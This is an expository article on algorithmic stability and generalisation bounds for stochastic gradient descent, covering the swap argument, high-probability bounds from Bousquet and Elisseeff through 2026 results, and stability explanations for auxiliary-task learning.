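# Algorithmic stability and generalisation in stochastic gradient training, with its consequences for multi-task and auxiliary learning

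## What is the generalisation gap, and what would it mean for training to be stable?

The generalisation gap of a trained model is its average loss on new data minus its average loss on its training data. A training procedure is algorithmically stable if swapping one training example for another barely changes the model it returns. Models trained by a stable procedure have a small gap on average. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, used this relationship to prove precise bounds for several standard learning methods. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, extended it to stochastic gradient descent, the family of methods used to train nearly all neural networks. More recently, researchers have asked whether stability can also explain the old practical trick of training a model on an extra task to make it better at the main one.

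### Risk, gap and the gradient step

The setting is an unknown probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over examples. For an image classifier, an example $z$ is a picture together with its correct label. The training set, or sample, $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ consists of $n$ independent draws from $\mathcal{D}$. A model is a vector $w$ of parameters (for a neural network, all of its weights), and the loss $f(w; z)$ is a non-negative number that measures how badly the model does on $z$. Two averages of this loss matter. The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example, and the empirical risk is the average over the sample:

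$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\, f(w; z), \qquad R_S(w) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(w; z_i).$$

Nobody can compute $R$ exactly, because nobody knows $\mathcal{D}$; a held-out test set gives an estimate. A learning algorithm $A$ takes the sample and returns parameters $A(S)$, usually with some randomness of its own, and the generalisation gap is

$$\text{gap} = R(A(S)) - R_S(A(S)).$$

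The gap is positive when the training loss is lower than the expected loss on new data. Hardt and colleagues subtract in the other order, but this does not affect their results because they bound the absolute value.

If the parameters are fixed before the examples are drawn, there is no gap on average, because $R_S$ is an average over draws from $\mathcal{D}$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, attributes the gap to the fact that training chooses the parameters using the same examples that are then used to score them.

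Rearranging the definition gives the identity that everything else hangs on:

$$\underbrace{R(A(S))}_{\text{test loss}} = \underbrace{R_S(A(S))}_{\text{training loss}} + \text{gap}.$$

Users of a model care about the left-hand side. A bound on the gap controls only one of the two terms on the right, so it does not guarantee a good model. An extreme case is an algorithm that ignores its data, such as the one Bousquet and Elisseeff mention in *Algorithmic Stability and Generalization Performance*, which always outputs the null function. Similarly, suppose half of all pictures show cats and half show dogs, and the algorithm answers "cat" whatever the sample contains. It is wrong on about half of the training pictures and half of new ones. Its expected gap is exactly zero and it is perfectly stable, but it has learned nothing. At the other extreme, a lookup table stores every training picture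 with its label and answers "cat" to anything else. Its training error is zero and its error on new pictures is one half, so its gap is also one half.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) falls somewhere between those two. It starts from some $w_0$ and at each step $t$ picks one training example, with index $i_t$, and moves the parameters a little way downhill on that example's loss:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t \nabla f(w_t; z_{i_t}).$$

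Here $\alpha_t > 0$ is the step size and $\nabla f$ is the gradient with respect to $w$. SGD either draws the index uniformly at random at each step or takes the next entry in a shuffled list. Practical training averages the gradient over a small batch of examples, but the basic theory uses one example at a time. Training runs for $T$ steps, and one pass through the sample is an epoch. If training stops after a single pass, no example has influenced the parameters before SGD uses it, and classical results bound the population risk directly. These guarantees no longer apply from the second pass on, because SGD then reuses examples that have already shaped the parameters. Since real training usually makes many passes, Hardt and colleagues turned to stability largely to obtain guarantees that cover them.

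### Lipschitz, smooth and convex losses

How far a single example can push SGD off course depends on the shape of the loss. Four properties recur in the proofs.

A loss is $L$-Lipschitz if its gradient never has norm above $L$. It follows that $|f(u; z) - f(v; z)| \le L \lVert u - v \rVert$, so two models with nearby parameters have nearby losses. It also follows that one SGD step moves the parameters by at most $\alpha_t L$. A loss is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved: $\lVert \nabla f(u) - \nabla f(v) \rVert \le \beta \lVert u - v \rVert$. It is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangents, and $\mu$-strongly convex if the graph rises above each tangent at least as fast as a parabola:

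$$f(u) \ge f(v) + \langle \nabla f(v), u - v \rangle + \frac{\mu}{2} \lVert u - v \rVert^2.$$

Setting $\mu = 0$ recovers plain convexity. With a single parameter $w$, four familiar curves separate the properties.

| Loss | Lipschitz | Smooth | Convex | Strongly convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert w \rvert$ | yes, $L = 1$ | no: the slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero | yes | no |
| $\log(1 + e^{-w})$ | yes, $L = 1$ | yes, $\beta = 1/4$ | yes | no: it flattens out far from zero |
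| $w^2/2$ | no: the slope is $w$, which has no limit | yes, $\beta = 1$ | yes | yes, $\mu = 1$ |
| $1 - \cos w$ | yes, $L = 1$ | yes, $\beta = 1$ | no | no |

A loss that is strongly convex on the whole line, like the one in the third row, has unbounded slope, so it cannot also be Lipschitz there. Hardt and colleagues avoid this problem by confining the parameters to a bounded set. On the interval from −5 to 5, for instance, $w^2/2$ is Lipschitz with $L = 5$. Neural network losses are not convex in the weights, so the last of the four curves is the closest to them, and the theory gives the weakest guarantees for that curve.

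### Two runs that differ in one example

If SGD runs on two training sets of $n$ examples that differ in only one position, with the same starting point and the same sequence of random choices, the two runs are identical until the step that uses the differing example. Under random selection, each step has only a $1/n$ chance of using it. After that step the parameters differ, so even steps on shared examples update two slightly different models.

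Estimating a mean is a simple example. Let the examples be numbers between 0 and 1 and the loss be $(w - z)^2/2$, so that each step moves $w$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the current example. Let $\alpha = 0.1$, and let the one example that differs between the two samples be 1 in one and 0 in the other. The step on that example separates the two runs by 0.1. Every later step on a shared example multiplies the distance by 0.9, so after twenty of them it is down to about 0.012, and the effect of the replacement fades. With a loss like $1 - \cos w$, the distance can grow instead. Near the maximum at $w = \pi$, a shared step with the same $\alpha$ multiplies the distance by nearly 1.1, and two runs that start very close together on either side of the maximum end up at different minima.

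Training is stable if the two models end up with nearly the same loss on any given example. The formal version, uniform stability, takes the largest change in expected loss over all such pairs of datasets and all test points. Intuitively, stability keeps the generalisation gap small because if a model would have done about as well on a picture without training on it, its training loss is a fair guide to its loss on new pictures.

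The thought experiment is also easy to carry out, and Hardt and colleagues did so with image classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and a recurrent language model on the Penn Treebank corpus. They removed a random example from the training set, copied the remaining set, and replaced one example in the copy with the removed one, so that the two sets differed in a single example. Then they trained a network on each set with the same random seed and recorded the distance between the networks' corresponding layers every 100 updates. The distance between the parameters and the gap between training and test error often rose together. They need not have, because two networks can have quite different weights and still make the same predictions, so requiring the parameters to be close is stricter than requiring stability.

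### Why not count the capacity of the model class?

The older way to bound the gap looks at the set of models the algorithm could have returned. Bousquet and Elisseeff set the two approaches side by side as two probabilities. For a tolerance $\tau$,

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\, |R_S(A(S)) - R(A(S))| > \tau \,\big] \quad \text{against} \quad \mathbb{P}\big[\, \sup_{w} |R_S(w) - R(w)| > \tau \,\big].$$

The second covers every model in the class at once and depends on the class's capacity. The best-known measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that models in the class can label in every possible way. For networks of simple threshold units with $p$ parameters, Zhao derives a VC dimension of at most order $p \log p$, and the resulting bound is informative only when the number of examples is at least comparable with $p$. Many networks have far more parameters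 than examples. Zhao also describes experiments in which Zhang and colleagues gave real images random labels and found that SGD could still fit them almost perfectly. A class that flexible contains models that fit the training data perfectly but predict uselessly everywhere else, and a bound over the whole class has to cover those too.

A generalisation argument about the training algorithm can leave out functions that training never reaches. The stability bounds for SGD depend on the step sizes, the number of steps, the number of examples and the shape of the loss, but not explicitly on the number of parameters. In the 1970s, Rogers, Devroye and Wagner used stability to bound the error of the $k$-nearest-neighbours rule, which labels a point by a vote among the closest training examples. Capacity bounds are no help with this rule because its VC dimension is infinite, but replacing one training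 example changes its predictions only near that example. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes stability as probably the only widely used technique for proving generalisation bounds besides uniform convergence over a class.

This approach is attractive for large networks, but uniform stability takes the worst case over all datasets, including randomly labelled ones. A procedure that memorises random labels when trained on them is therefore not uniformly stable, however well it behaves on natural data. To tighten the bounds, researchers have moved from worst-case measures towards ones that depend on the data (*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, 2026).

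### End tasks and auxiliary losses

Multi-task learning means training one model on several tasks together, usually with shared internal layers and a separate output for each task. Ordinarily the model's performance on every task matters, but in auxiliary learning only its test performance on one task, the end task, does. An auxiliary loss is an extra training objective used solely to improve the end task. *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats auxiliary learning as a sub-field of multi-task learning for this reason. There are typically one to ten auxiliary tasks, and about 300 counts as large, but *Auxiliary Gene Learning* (2025), a paper on predicting gene expression, uses roughly 20,000.

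Pretraining followed by fine-tuning uses the two objectives in sequence. The language model RoBERTa, for example, first learns to fill in missing words across a large body of text, and a user then trains it further on a small labelled dataset. *AANG* (Dery, Michel and colleagues, 2022) defines auxiliary learning broadly enough to include this, but its theory covers the case where both objectives are present throughout training. The end task has loss $f_e$ and the auxiliary task has loss $f_a$. At each step, SGD takes an example from the end task with probability $\lambda_e$ and from the auxiliary task with probability $\lambda_a = 1 - \lambda_e$. Descending on the weighted sum $\lambda_e f_e + \lambda_a f_a$ at every step instead would give the same direction on average.

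The usual explanation for why auxiliary tasks help goes back to Caruana in 1997 and Baxter in 2000: related tasks lead the network to a shared representation that suits them all. Dery and colleagues propose another possible explanation, that "auxiliary learning results in more stable optimization end-points". If they are right, mixing in auxiliary steps makes the final parameters less sensitive to any one end-task example, which shrinks the end-task generalisation gap. The test loss then falls unless the end-task training loss rises by at least as much as the gap shrinks.

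The claim that auxiliary training improves stability is somewhat plausible at first. With $n_e$ end-task examples, each one is now sampled with probability $\lambda_e / n_e$ per step instead of $1/n_e$, so over the same number of steps it has fewer chances to affect the model. But by the same reasoning, $\lambda_e = 0$ would be best. A model that never trains on the end task has an expected end-task gap of zero, for the same reason as the classifier that always answers "cat". A useful version of the claim has to show that auxiliary training improves stability without simply neglecting the end task.

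Test scores also cannot show whether an improvement came from a lower training loss, a smaller generalisation gap or both. On five small text-classification datasets, Dery and colleagues raised the average score from 77.97 with ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa to 82.21 with 24 auxiliary objectives. The gain is substantial, but the main experiments do not measure stability.

There is at least one setting where an auxiliary task helps and the gap plays no part. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, study networks that receive a brand-new random input at every step, with noisy labels from a fixed "teacher" network. There is no stored training set to overfit. For linear networks with small step sizes, a weight of 1 on the main loss and a weight of $b$ on the auxiliary loss, they find that the auxiliary task multiplies the long-run error by

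$$1 - \rho^2\, \frac{b(1 - b)}{1 + b},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two tasks' output weights. The best choice is $b = \sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.41, whatever the correlation. When the tasks coincide, the error falls by about 17 per cent; when they are uncorrelated it does not change. The gain comes from gradient noise: each auxiliary label carries its own independent error, and the errors in the two gradients partly cancel.

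## Why does a stable learner have a small generalisation gap?

The generalisation gap of a learning algorithm, averaged over training sets, is at most its uniform stability ε, and the proof takes a few lines. Proving that the gap is small on nearly every training set is much harder, and the best possible dependence on ε became known only in 2026. Both results depend on how one measures the effect of a single example.

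### Deleting an example and replacing one

Bousquet and Elisseeff measure this effect by deletion. Write $S^{\setminus i}$ for the sample $S$ without its $i$-th example. For a deterministic algorithm $A$ that ignores the order of its examples, they define stability by asking that one of these quantities be small for every $i$:

| Notion | Quantity that must be small |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis stability | $\mathbb{E}_{S,z} \lvert f(A(S); z) - f(A(S^{\setminus i}); z) \rvert$, with $z$ a fresh example |
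| Pointwise hypothesis stability | $\mathbb{E}_{S} \lvert f(A(S); z_i) - f(A(S^{\setminus i}); z_i) \rvert$, with $z_i$ the deleted example |
| Uniform stability | $\sup_{S,z} \lvert f(A(S); z) - f(A(S^{\setminus i}); z) \rvert$ |

Uniform stability is the strongest of the three because it is defined by the worst sample and the worst test point, while the other two are averages. An algorithm that is uniformly stable at some level therefore also satisfies the other two at that level.

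Hypothesis stability is the oldest notion of stability. Rogers and Wagner showed in 1978 that it bounds the variance of the leave-one-out error, which is the average loss when each training example is predicted by a model trained on the others. A year later, Devroye and Wagner proved that the $k$-nearest-neighbours rule has hypothesis stability of at most $(4/n)\sqrt{k/2\pi}$ when the loss counts errors. Kearns and Ron introduced the name "hypothesis stability" in 1999.

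The case $k = 1$ shows why it matters whether the loss is measured at a fresh example or at the deleted one. Deleting $z_i$ changes predictions only in the region closer to $z_i$ than to any other training point. The $n$ regions cover the space, so their probabilities sum to 1 and average $1/n$. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) uses this argument to bound the rule's hypothesis stability by $1/n$. But if the labels are coin flips, the rule has a gap of one half however large $n$ is, like the lookup table, because each training point is its own nearest neighbour. Hypothesis stability therefore controls the distance between the risk and the leave-one-out error, but not the gap. Pointwise hypothesis stability does reflect the gap, because deleting $z_i$ raises the expected loss at $z_i$ from zero to one half.

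Uniform stability is of limited use when the loss counts errors, because for a deterministic classifier the stability constant can only be 0 or 1. It is 0 if changing one training example never alters a prediction, and 1 if some change turns a right answer into a wrong one. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this by using classifiers that output a real-valued score, with a loss that falls linearly from 1 at the decision boundary to 0 at a chosen margin on the correct side.

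For SGD it is more convenient to replace an example than to delete it, since the two runs then have the same number of examples and can share every random choice. Hardt and colleagues define ε this way, as the smallest number for which

$$\sup_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_A \big[ f(A(S); z) - f(A(S'); z) \big] \le \varepsilon$$

holds for all neighbouring datasets $S$ and $S'$. The expectation is over the algorithm's own randomness only. There is no need for an absolute value, because $S$ and $S'$ can trade places.

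If an algorithm has uniform stability $\varepsilon_{\text{del}}$ under deletion, then its stability under replacement satisfies $\varepsilon \le 2\varepsilon_{\text{del}}$, because one can replace an example by deleting it and then adding the new one. Much of the confusion over constants in this literature comes from this factor of two. Stability under replacement does not imply stability under deletion. An algorithm that predicts "cat" for every input when the training set size $n$ is even and "dog" when $n$ is odd has $\varepsilon = 0$, yet deleting one example changes every prediction.

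### The swap argument

The proof that the expected gap is at most ε compares a model that was trained on an example with one that was not. Let $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ be the sample, and let $z'_1, \dots, z'_n$ be $n$ more examples drawn independently from the same distribution. Let $S^{(i)}$ be $S$ with $z_i$ replaced by $z'_i$. All expectations below are over both sets of examples and the algorithm's randomness.

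1. The example $z'_i$ played no part in training $A(S)$, so the expected loss on it is the expected risk. For every $i$, $\;\mathbb{E}\, R(A(S)) = \mathbb{E}\, f(A(S); z'_i)$.

2. By definition, the expected training loss is $\;\mathbb{E}\, R_S(A(S)) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbb{E}\, f(A(S); z_i)$.

3. Since $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are independent draws from one distribution, exchanging their names changes no expectation. The exchange turns $S$ into $S^{(i)}$, so $\;\mathbb{E}\, f(A(S); z_i) = \mathbb{E}\, f(A(S^{(i)}); z'_i)$.

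4. Averaging line 1 over $i$ and subtracting line 2, rewritten by line 3, gives
$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[ f(A(S); z'_i) - f(A(S^{(i)}); z'_i) \big].$$

5. The datasets $S$ and $S^{(i)}$ are neighbouring. Whatever values the examples take, the difference in brackets, averaged over the algorithm's randomness, lies between −ε and ε. Hence $\lvert \mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] \rvert \le \varepsilon$.

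Hardt and colleagues adapted this proof from a lemma of Bousquet and Elisseeff to cover randomised algorithms. Line 4 is an exact identity, and the bound becomes loose only in line 5, which replaces an average with the worst case. Proofs that use on-average or data-dependent stability start from the same identity.

Estimating the mean of fair coin flips shows how loose the bound in line 5 can be. Let the examples be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let the algorithm return the sample mean, and let the loss be $(w - z)^2/2$. The expected risk is $\frac{1}{8}(1 + \frac{1}{n})$ and the expected training loss is $\frac{1}{8}(1 - \frac{1}{n})$, so the expected gap is $1/(4n)$. Changing one flip moves the mean by $1/n$. The loss changes most when the sample is all ones and the test point is 0, which makes ε just under $1/n$. With 100 flips, the expected gap is 0.0025 and ε is 0.00995. The bound is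 about four times the expected gap, but both shrink at the rate $1/n$.

### From the average to a single training set

An expected gap near zero does not guarantee a small gap on the one training set a user has, because large positive and negative gaps can cancel in the average. Markov's inequality, the usual way to get from an average to a probability, requires a quantity that is never negative, so it does not apply to the gap, as Feldman and Vondrak (2018) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. Bousquet and Elisseeff gave two ways around this problem for losses between 0 and $M$.

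One is to bound the average of the squared gap. They show that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{gap}^2\big] \le \frac{M^2}{2n} + 3M\, \mathbb{E}\, \lvert f(A(S); z_i) - f(A(S^{(i)}); z_i) \rvert .$$

Chebyshev's inequality says that the gap exceeds $t$ with probability at most $\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}^2]/t^2$. Setting this probability to δ gives their bound for an algorithm with pointwise hypothesis stability $\varepsilon_{\text{pt}}$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the sample,

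$$R(A(S)) \le R_S(A(S)) + \sqrt{\frac{M^2 + 12 M n\, \varepsilon_{\text{pt}}}{2 n \delta}} .$$

The published proof has a small error. It compares $S$ with $S^{(i)}$ in two steps, through $S^{\setminus i}$, and uses pointwise stability for both. But $z_i$ belongs to neither $S^{\setminus i}$ nor $S^{(i)}$, so the second step needs ordinary hypothesis stability. Elisseeff and colleagues credit Poggio and colleagues with finding a mistake in the definition, and correct it by comparing $S$ with $S^{(i)}$ directly. The bound also holds if the algorithm is uniformly stable, since uniform stability covers both steps.

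The other way uses McDiarmid's inequality. Suppose that changing the $i$-th of $n$ independent variables changes a quantity $F$ by at most $c_i$. Then

$$\mathbb{P}\big[F - \mathbb{E}F \ge t\big] \le \exp\!\Big(\frac{-2t^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}\Big).$$

Take $F$ to be the gap of an algorithm with uniform stability $\varepsilon_{\text{del}}$ under deletion. Replacing one example moves the risk by at most $2\varepsilon_{\text{del}}$. It moves the training loss by at most $2\varepsilon_{\text{del}} + M/n$, where the extra $M/n$ appears because one of the examples being scored is also new. So every $c_i$ is $4\varepsilon_{\text{del}} + M/n$. Adding the expected gap, which is at most $2\varepsilon_{\text{del}}$, gives, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

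$$R(A(S)) \le R_S(A(S)) + 2\varepsilon_{\text{del}} + \big(4 n\, \varepsilon_{\text{del}} + M\big) \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The two bounds differ most when δ is small. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 multiplies the Chebyshev term by 10 and the McDiarmid term by only 1.6. Such small values come up in practice when a guarantee must hold for many models at once. For 100 candidate models and a total failure probability of 0.05, each guarantee must fail with probability at most 0.0005. Elisseeff and colleagues give this as the reason for wanting uniform stability.

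They also extended both kinds of bound to algorithms with internal randomness, such as neural networks with random initial weights and bagging, which averages models trained on random resamples of the data. They treat the random choices as a seed that is independent of the data and use the same seed before and after a deletion. Their version of uniform stability compares losses averaged over the seed, which is enough for the swap argument but does not control a single run. A high-probability bound on a single run also requires that no one random choice affects the loss much. If the seed consists of $T$ independent choices and changing one changes the loss by at most ρ, the bound gains a term $\rho\sqrt{2T \ln(2/\delta)}$, which vanishes only if ρ falls faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. Bagging meets this condition because each of the $T$ models has weight $1/T$.

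### A regularised kernel method in numbers

Bousquet and Elisseeff's main examples are kernel methods, which include support vector machines and kernel ridge regression. A kernel $k(x, x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs. It defines a space of functions $g$ with a norm $\lVert g \rVert_k$ such that $|g(x)| \le \lVert g \rVert_k \sqrt{k(x,x)}$. The algorithm returns the function that minimises

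$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(g; z_i) + \lambda \lVert g \rVert_k^2 ,$$

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the regularisation. Assume that $k(x,x) \le \kappa^2$ and that the loss is convex in the prediction $g(x)$, with slope at most σ.

Stability follows from the curvature of the penalty. The penalty makes the whole objective strongly convex with $\mu = 2\lambda$. Deleting one example removes a term whose slope, measured in the norm, is at most $\sigma\kappa/n$. The minimiser of a strongly convex function moves by at most the change in slope divided by the curvature, which here is $\sigma\kappa/(2\lambda n)$. A shift of that size changes any prediction by at most κ times as much, and any loss by at most σ times as much again. Therefore

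$$\varepsilon_{\text{del}} \le \frac{\sigma^2 \kappa^2}{2 \lambda n}.$$

Let σ = κ = M = 1, λ = 0.1 and $n$ = 10,000. Then $\varepsilon_{\text{del}}$ is at most 0.0005, ε is at most 0.001, and so is the expected gap. A soft-margin support vector machine fits this description if one measures its error with the clipped loss. At δ = 0.05 the McDiarmid bound is

$$0.001 + (20 + 1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{20{,}000}} = 0.001 + 21 \times 0.01224 \approx 0.258 .$$

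The expected gap contributes 0.001 of this. The $M$ term contributes 0.012, which is about the precision with which a separate test set of 10,000 examples could measure the risk. The remaining 0.245 comes from the $4n\varepsilon_{\text{del}}$ term, in which the stability parameter is multiplied by a factor of order $\sqrt{n}$ to get from the average to a single sample. Kernel ridge regression uses the squared loss, whose slope is up to 2 when labels and predictions both lie between 0 and 1. This makes $\varepsilon_{\text{del}}$ four times as large and raises the bound to 0.995, which is nearly vacuous for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

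A larger λ would tighten all of these bounds, but it would pull the function towards zero and raise the training loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff say that their method does not suit algorithms that only minimise training loss, and that a stable algorithm has to accept many training errors. For convex problems, Feldman and Vondrak put the best compromise between stability and fit at an ε of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. When ε equals $1/\sqrt{n}$, the stability term in the McDiarmid bound is $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$, or 2.4 at δ = 0.05, whatever the value of n.

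### Removing the factor of √n

McDiarmid's inequality allows for each of the $n$ examples to move the gap by the maximum amount, independently of the others. The movements then add up like the steps of a random walk, to about $\sqrt{n}$ times ε. This is too pessimistic, and the reason is easiest to see in the notation of *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019).

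For each $i$, train a model with a fresh draw in place of $z_i$, and let $g_i$ be its risk minus its loss on $z_i$, averaged over the fresh draw. The sum of the $g_i$ differs from $n$ times the gap by at most $2n\varepsilon$. Since the model behind $g_i$ never trained on $z_i$, the average of $g_i$ over $z_i$ is zero, whatever the other examples are. The expected square of the sum has $n$ squared terms, each at most $M^2$, and fewer than $n^2$ cross terms $\mathbb{E}[g_i g_j]$. A cross term would be zero if $z_j had no influence on $g_i$. But $z_j$ can change $g_i$ by up to $2\varepsilon$, and vice versa, so the cross term is at most $4\varepsilon^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives a mean square of at most $M^2/n + 4\varepsilon^2$. The typical size of the gap is then of order $\varepsilon + M/\sqrt{n}$, with no $\sqrt{n}$ multiplying $\varepsilon$.

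Feldman and Vondrak first proved a second-moment bound of this order, namely $16\varepsilon^2 + 2/n$ for losses between 0 and 1. A bound with the same dependence on ε and an exponential tail followed eight years later. The bounds below omit constants. They all share a sampling term of order $M\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ and differ in the term that involves ε.

| Year | Proved by | Stability term |
|---|---|---|
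| 2002 | Bousquet and Elisseeff | $\varepsilon\sqrt{n \log(1/\delta)}$ |
| 2018 | Feldman and Vondrak | $\sqrt{M \varepsilon \log(1/\delta)}$ |
| 2019 | the same two, in a second paper | $\varepsilon \log n\, \log(n/\delta)$ |
| 2019 | Bousquet and colleagues | $\varepsilon \log n\, \log(1/\delta)$ |
| 2026 | Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | $\varepsilon \log(1/\delta)$ |

The proof of the 2018 tail bound uses an idea from differential privacy. Suppose we run the algorithm on many independent datasets and then choose, by a rule that is itself stable, a run with nearly the largest gap. Since the whole procedure is stable, even this chosen gap is small on average, so large gaps must be rare. For the kernel method, the bound gives a gap of order $1/\sqrt{\lambda n}$, compared with $1/(\lambda\sqrt{n})$ from the 2002 theorem. Bousquet and Elisseeff had guessed that the better rate was possible and left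 it as an open problem.

*High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) made the stability term linear in ε, apart from logarithms. An algorithm with ε of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ then has a gap only slightly larger than the ordinary sampling error. This result gave the first nearly optimal high-probability bounds for SGD with several passes over the data. Bousquet and colleagues shortened the proof by bounding high moments of the sum of the $g_i$. They split the examples into halves, quarters and so on, and bound the contribution of each level separately. Their factor of $\log n$ arises because there are about $\log_2 n$ levels and each contributes the same amount.

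In August 2026 Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed that factor. They first bound the sum when every example is a random sign, which needs no splitting into levels. To pass to general data, they pair each example with an independent copy and let a random sign choose between the two. Their bound comes with explicit constants. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

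$$\lvert \text{gap} \rvert \le e\left[ 33\, \varepsilon \ln\frac{e^2}{\delta} + M \sqrt{\frac{2}{n} \ln\frac{e^2}{\delta}} \right].$$

These constants matter at ordinary sample sizes. For the kernel example with λ = 0.1 and $n$ = 10,000, the bounds with explicit constants come to:

| Bound | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, Chebyshev | 0.25 | 2.47 |
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, McDiarmid | 0.26 | 0.41 |
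| Feldman and Vondrak, second moment with Chebyshev | 0.066 | 0.66 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, tail bound | 0.83 | 1.14 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | 0.53 | 0.98 |

At δ = 0.05, the improved second moment cuts the bound from about 0.25 to 0.066. At δ = 0.0005, the McDiarmid bound from 2002 is still the smallest of the five. With λ held at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the logarithm-free bound becomes smaller than the 2002 bound at about 68,000 examples, and at a million examples it is 0.013, compared with 0.026 for the 2002 bound. The difference is greater at the compromise ε = $1/\sqrt{n}$, where the 2002 bound is vacuous for every $n$, while the logarithm-free bound drops below 1 at around 210,000 examples and keeps falling.

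A follow-up, *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, November 2026), improves the sampling term as well. It splits the gap into two parts by comparing the trained model's loss at each point with the loss at that point averaged over all possible training sets. This average does not depend on the actual training set, so its gap is plain sampling error, and stability has to control only the remainder. The resulting bound has the variance of the trained model's loss in place of $M^2$ in the main sampling term. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a risk of 0.01, this variance is at most 0.0099, which makes that term about ten times smaller. If the risk and ε are both of order $1/n$, the whole bound is also of order $1/n$ for a fixed δ.

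### What the lower bounds permit

Uniform stability alone cannot give a better rate than this. Liu and Lu showed in 2020 that some stable algorithms have a gap of order $\varepsilon + M/\sqrt{n}$ with constant probability, but their result left the dependence on δ open. Bousquet and colleagues gave a lower bound with the right dependence on δ for sums of functions like the $g_i$, but these functions take values as large as $n\varepsilon$, so they do not come from any learning algorithm with a bounded loss.

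Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, closed this gap with an actual learner. For all sufficiently large $n$ and any ε up to $M$, there is an algorithm with uniform stability ε and loss between 0 and $M$ such that, with probability at least δ,

$$\text{gap} \ge c\, \min\Big\{ M,\; \varepsilon \log\frac{1}{\delta} + M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} \Big\}$$

for a universal constant $c$. One and the same learning problem achieves this for every δ between $e^{-c'n}$ and $1/e$, where $c'$ is another constant. In *Algorithmic Stability I*, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen extend the matching bounds to every sample size and drop the lower limit on δ.

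Dewasurendra's learner is a regression algorithm whose inputs contain a huge number of uninformative random ±1 features, typically exponential in $n$. On most samples each feature is roughly balanced between +1 and −1, but on rare samples one feature is strongly lopsided, and the learner gives it a weight that grows with the imbalance. One example can change the weight only slightly, so the learner is stable. The weight lowers the loss on the lopsided training sample but not on new data, where the feature is balanced again. The risk is exactly $M/2$ whatever the sample, so the gap comes entirely from the lowered training loss.

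The upper and lower bounds now agree on the rate but not on the constants. If all its constants were 1, the logarithm-free bound would be about 0.02 in the kernel example instead of 0.53. No real training method resembles Dewasurendra's learner, and a particular algorithm may well have a much smaller gap than the worst case. But as Dewasurendra points out, proving this would require information beyond ε and $M$, such as the curvature of the loss, the algorithm's randomness or its stability on the data at hand.

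## How is stochastic gradient descent shown to be stable?

The bounds in the last section take ε as given, so they are useful only for algorithms whose ε can be calculated. Hardt and colleagues derive an upper bound on ε for SGD by following the algorithm step by step on two neighbouring datasets. Their proof needs little more than the triangle inequality, and the bound depends heavily on whether the loss is convex, strongly convex or neither.

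### The growth recursion

Run SGD on neighbouring datasets $S$ and $S'$ with the same starting point and random choices, and call the parameters after $t$ steps $w_t$ and $w'_t$. The quantity to follow is the distance $d_t = \lVert w_t - w'_t \rVert$, which starts at zero. If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz, then for every test point $z$

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lvert f(w_T; z) - f(w'_T; z) \rvert \le L\, \mathbb{E}\, d_T ,$$

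so a bound on the expected distance, multiplied by $L$, is a bound on ε.

One step of SGD on an example $z$ is the map $G(w) = w - \alpha \nabla f(w; z)$. It is η-expansive if $\lVert G(u) - G(v) \rVert \le \eta \lVert u - v \rVert$ for all $u$ and $v$. The step pulls any two parameter vectors closer together if η is below 1, but can push them apart if η is above 1.

If the index drawn at step $t$ points to a shared example, both runs apply the same map, so $d_{t+1} \le \eta\, d_t$. If it points to the replaced example, the runs apply different maps, and there are two ways to bound the result. Each run moves by at most $\alpha_t L$, which gives $d_{t+1} \le d_t + 2\alpha_t L$. Alternatively, suppose for a moment that the second run used the first run's example. The distance would then be at most $\eta\, d_t$, and switching to the correct example changes the second run's step by at most $2\alpha_t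 L$. Taking the better of the two,

$$d_{t+1} \le \min(\eta, 1)\, d_t + 2\alpha_t L .$$

SGD draws each index afresh, so the draw at step $t$ is independent of $d_t$, and the replaced example comes up with probability $1/n$. Averaging the two cases gives the growth recursion:

$$\mathbb{E}\, d_{t+1} \le \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\, \eta\, \mathbb{E}\, d_t + \frac{1}{n}\Big( \min(\eta, 1)\, \mathbb{E}\, d_t + 2\alpha_t L \Big).$$

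At each step, the replaced example adds at most $2\alpha_t L/n$ to the expected distance, whatever the shape of the loss. The shape matters only through η, which determines how later steps change the existing distance.

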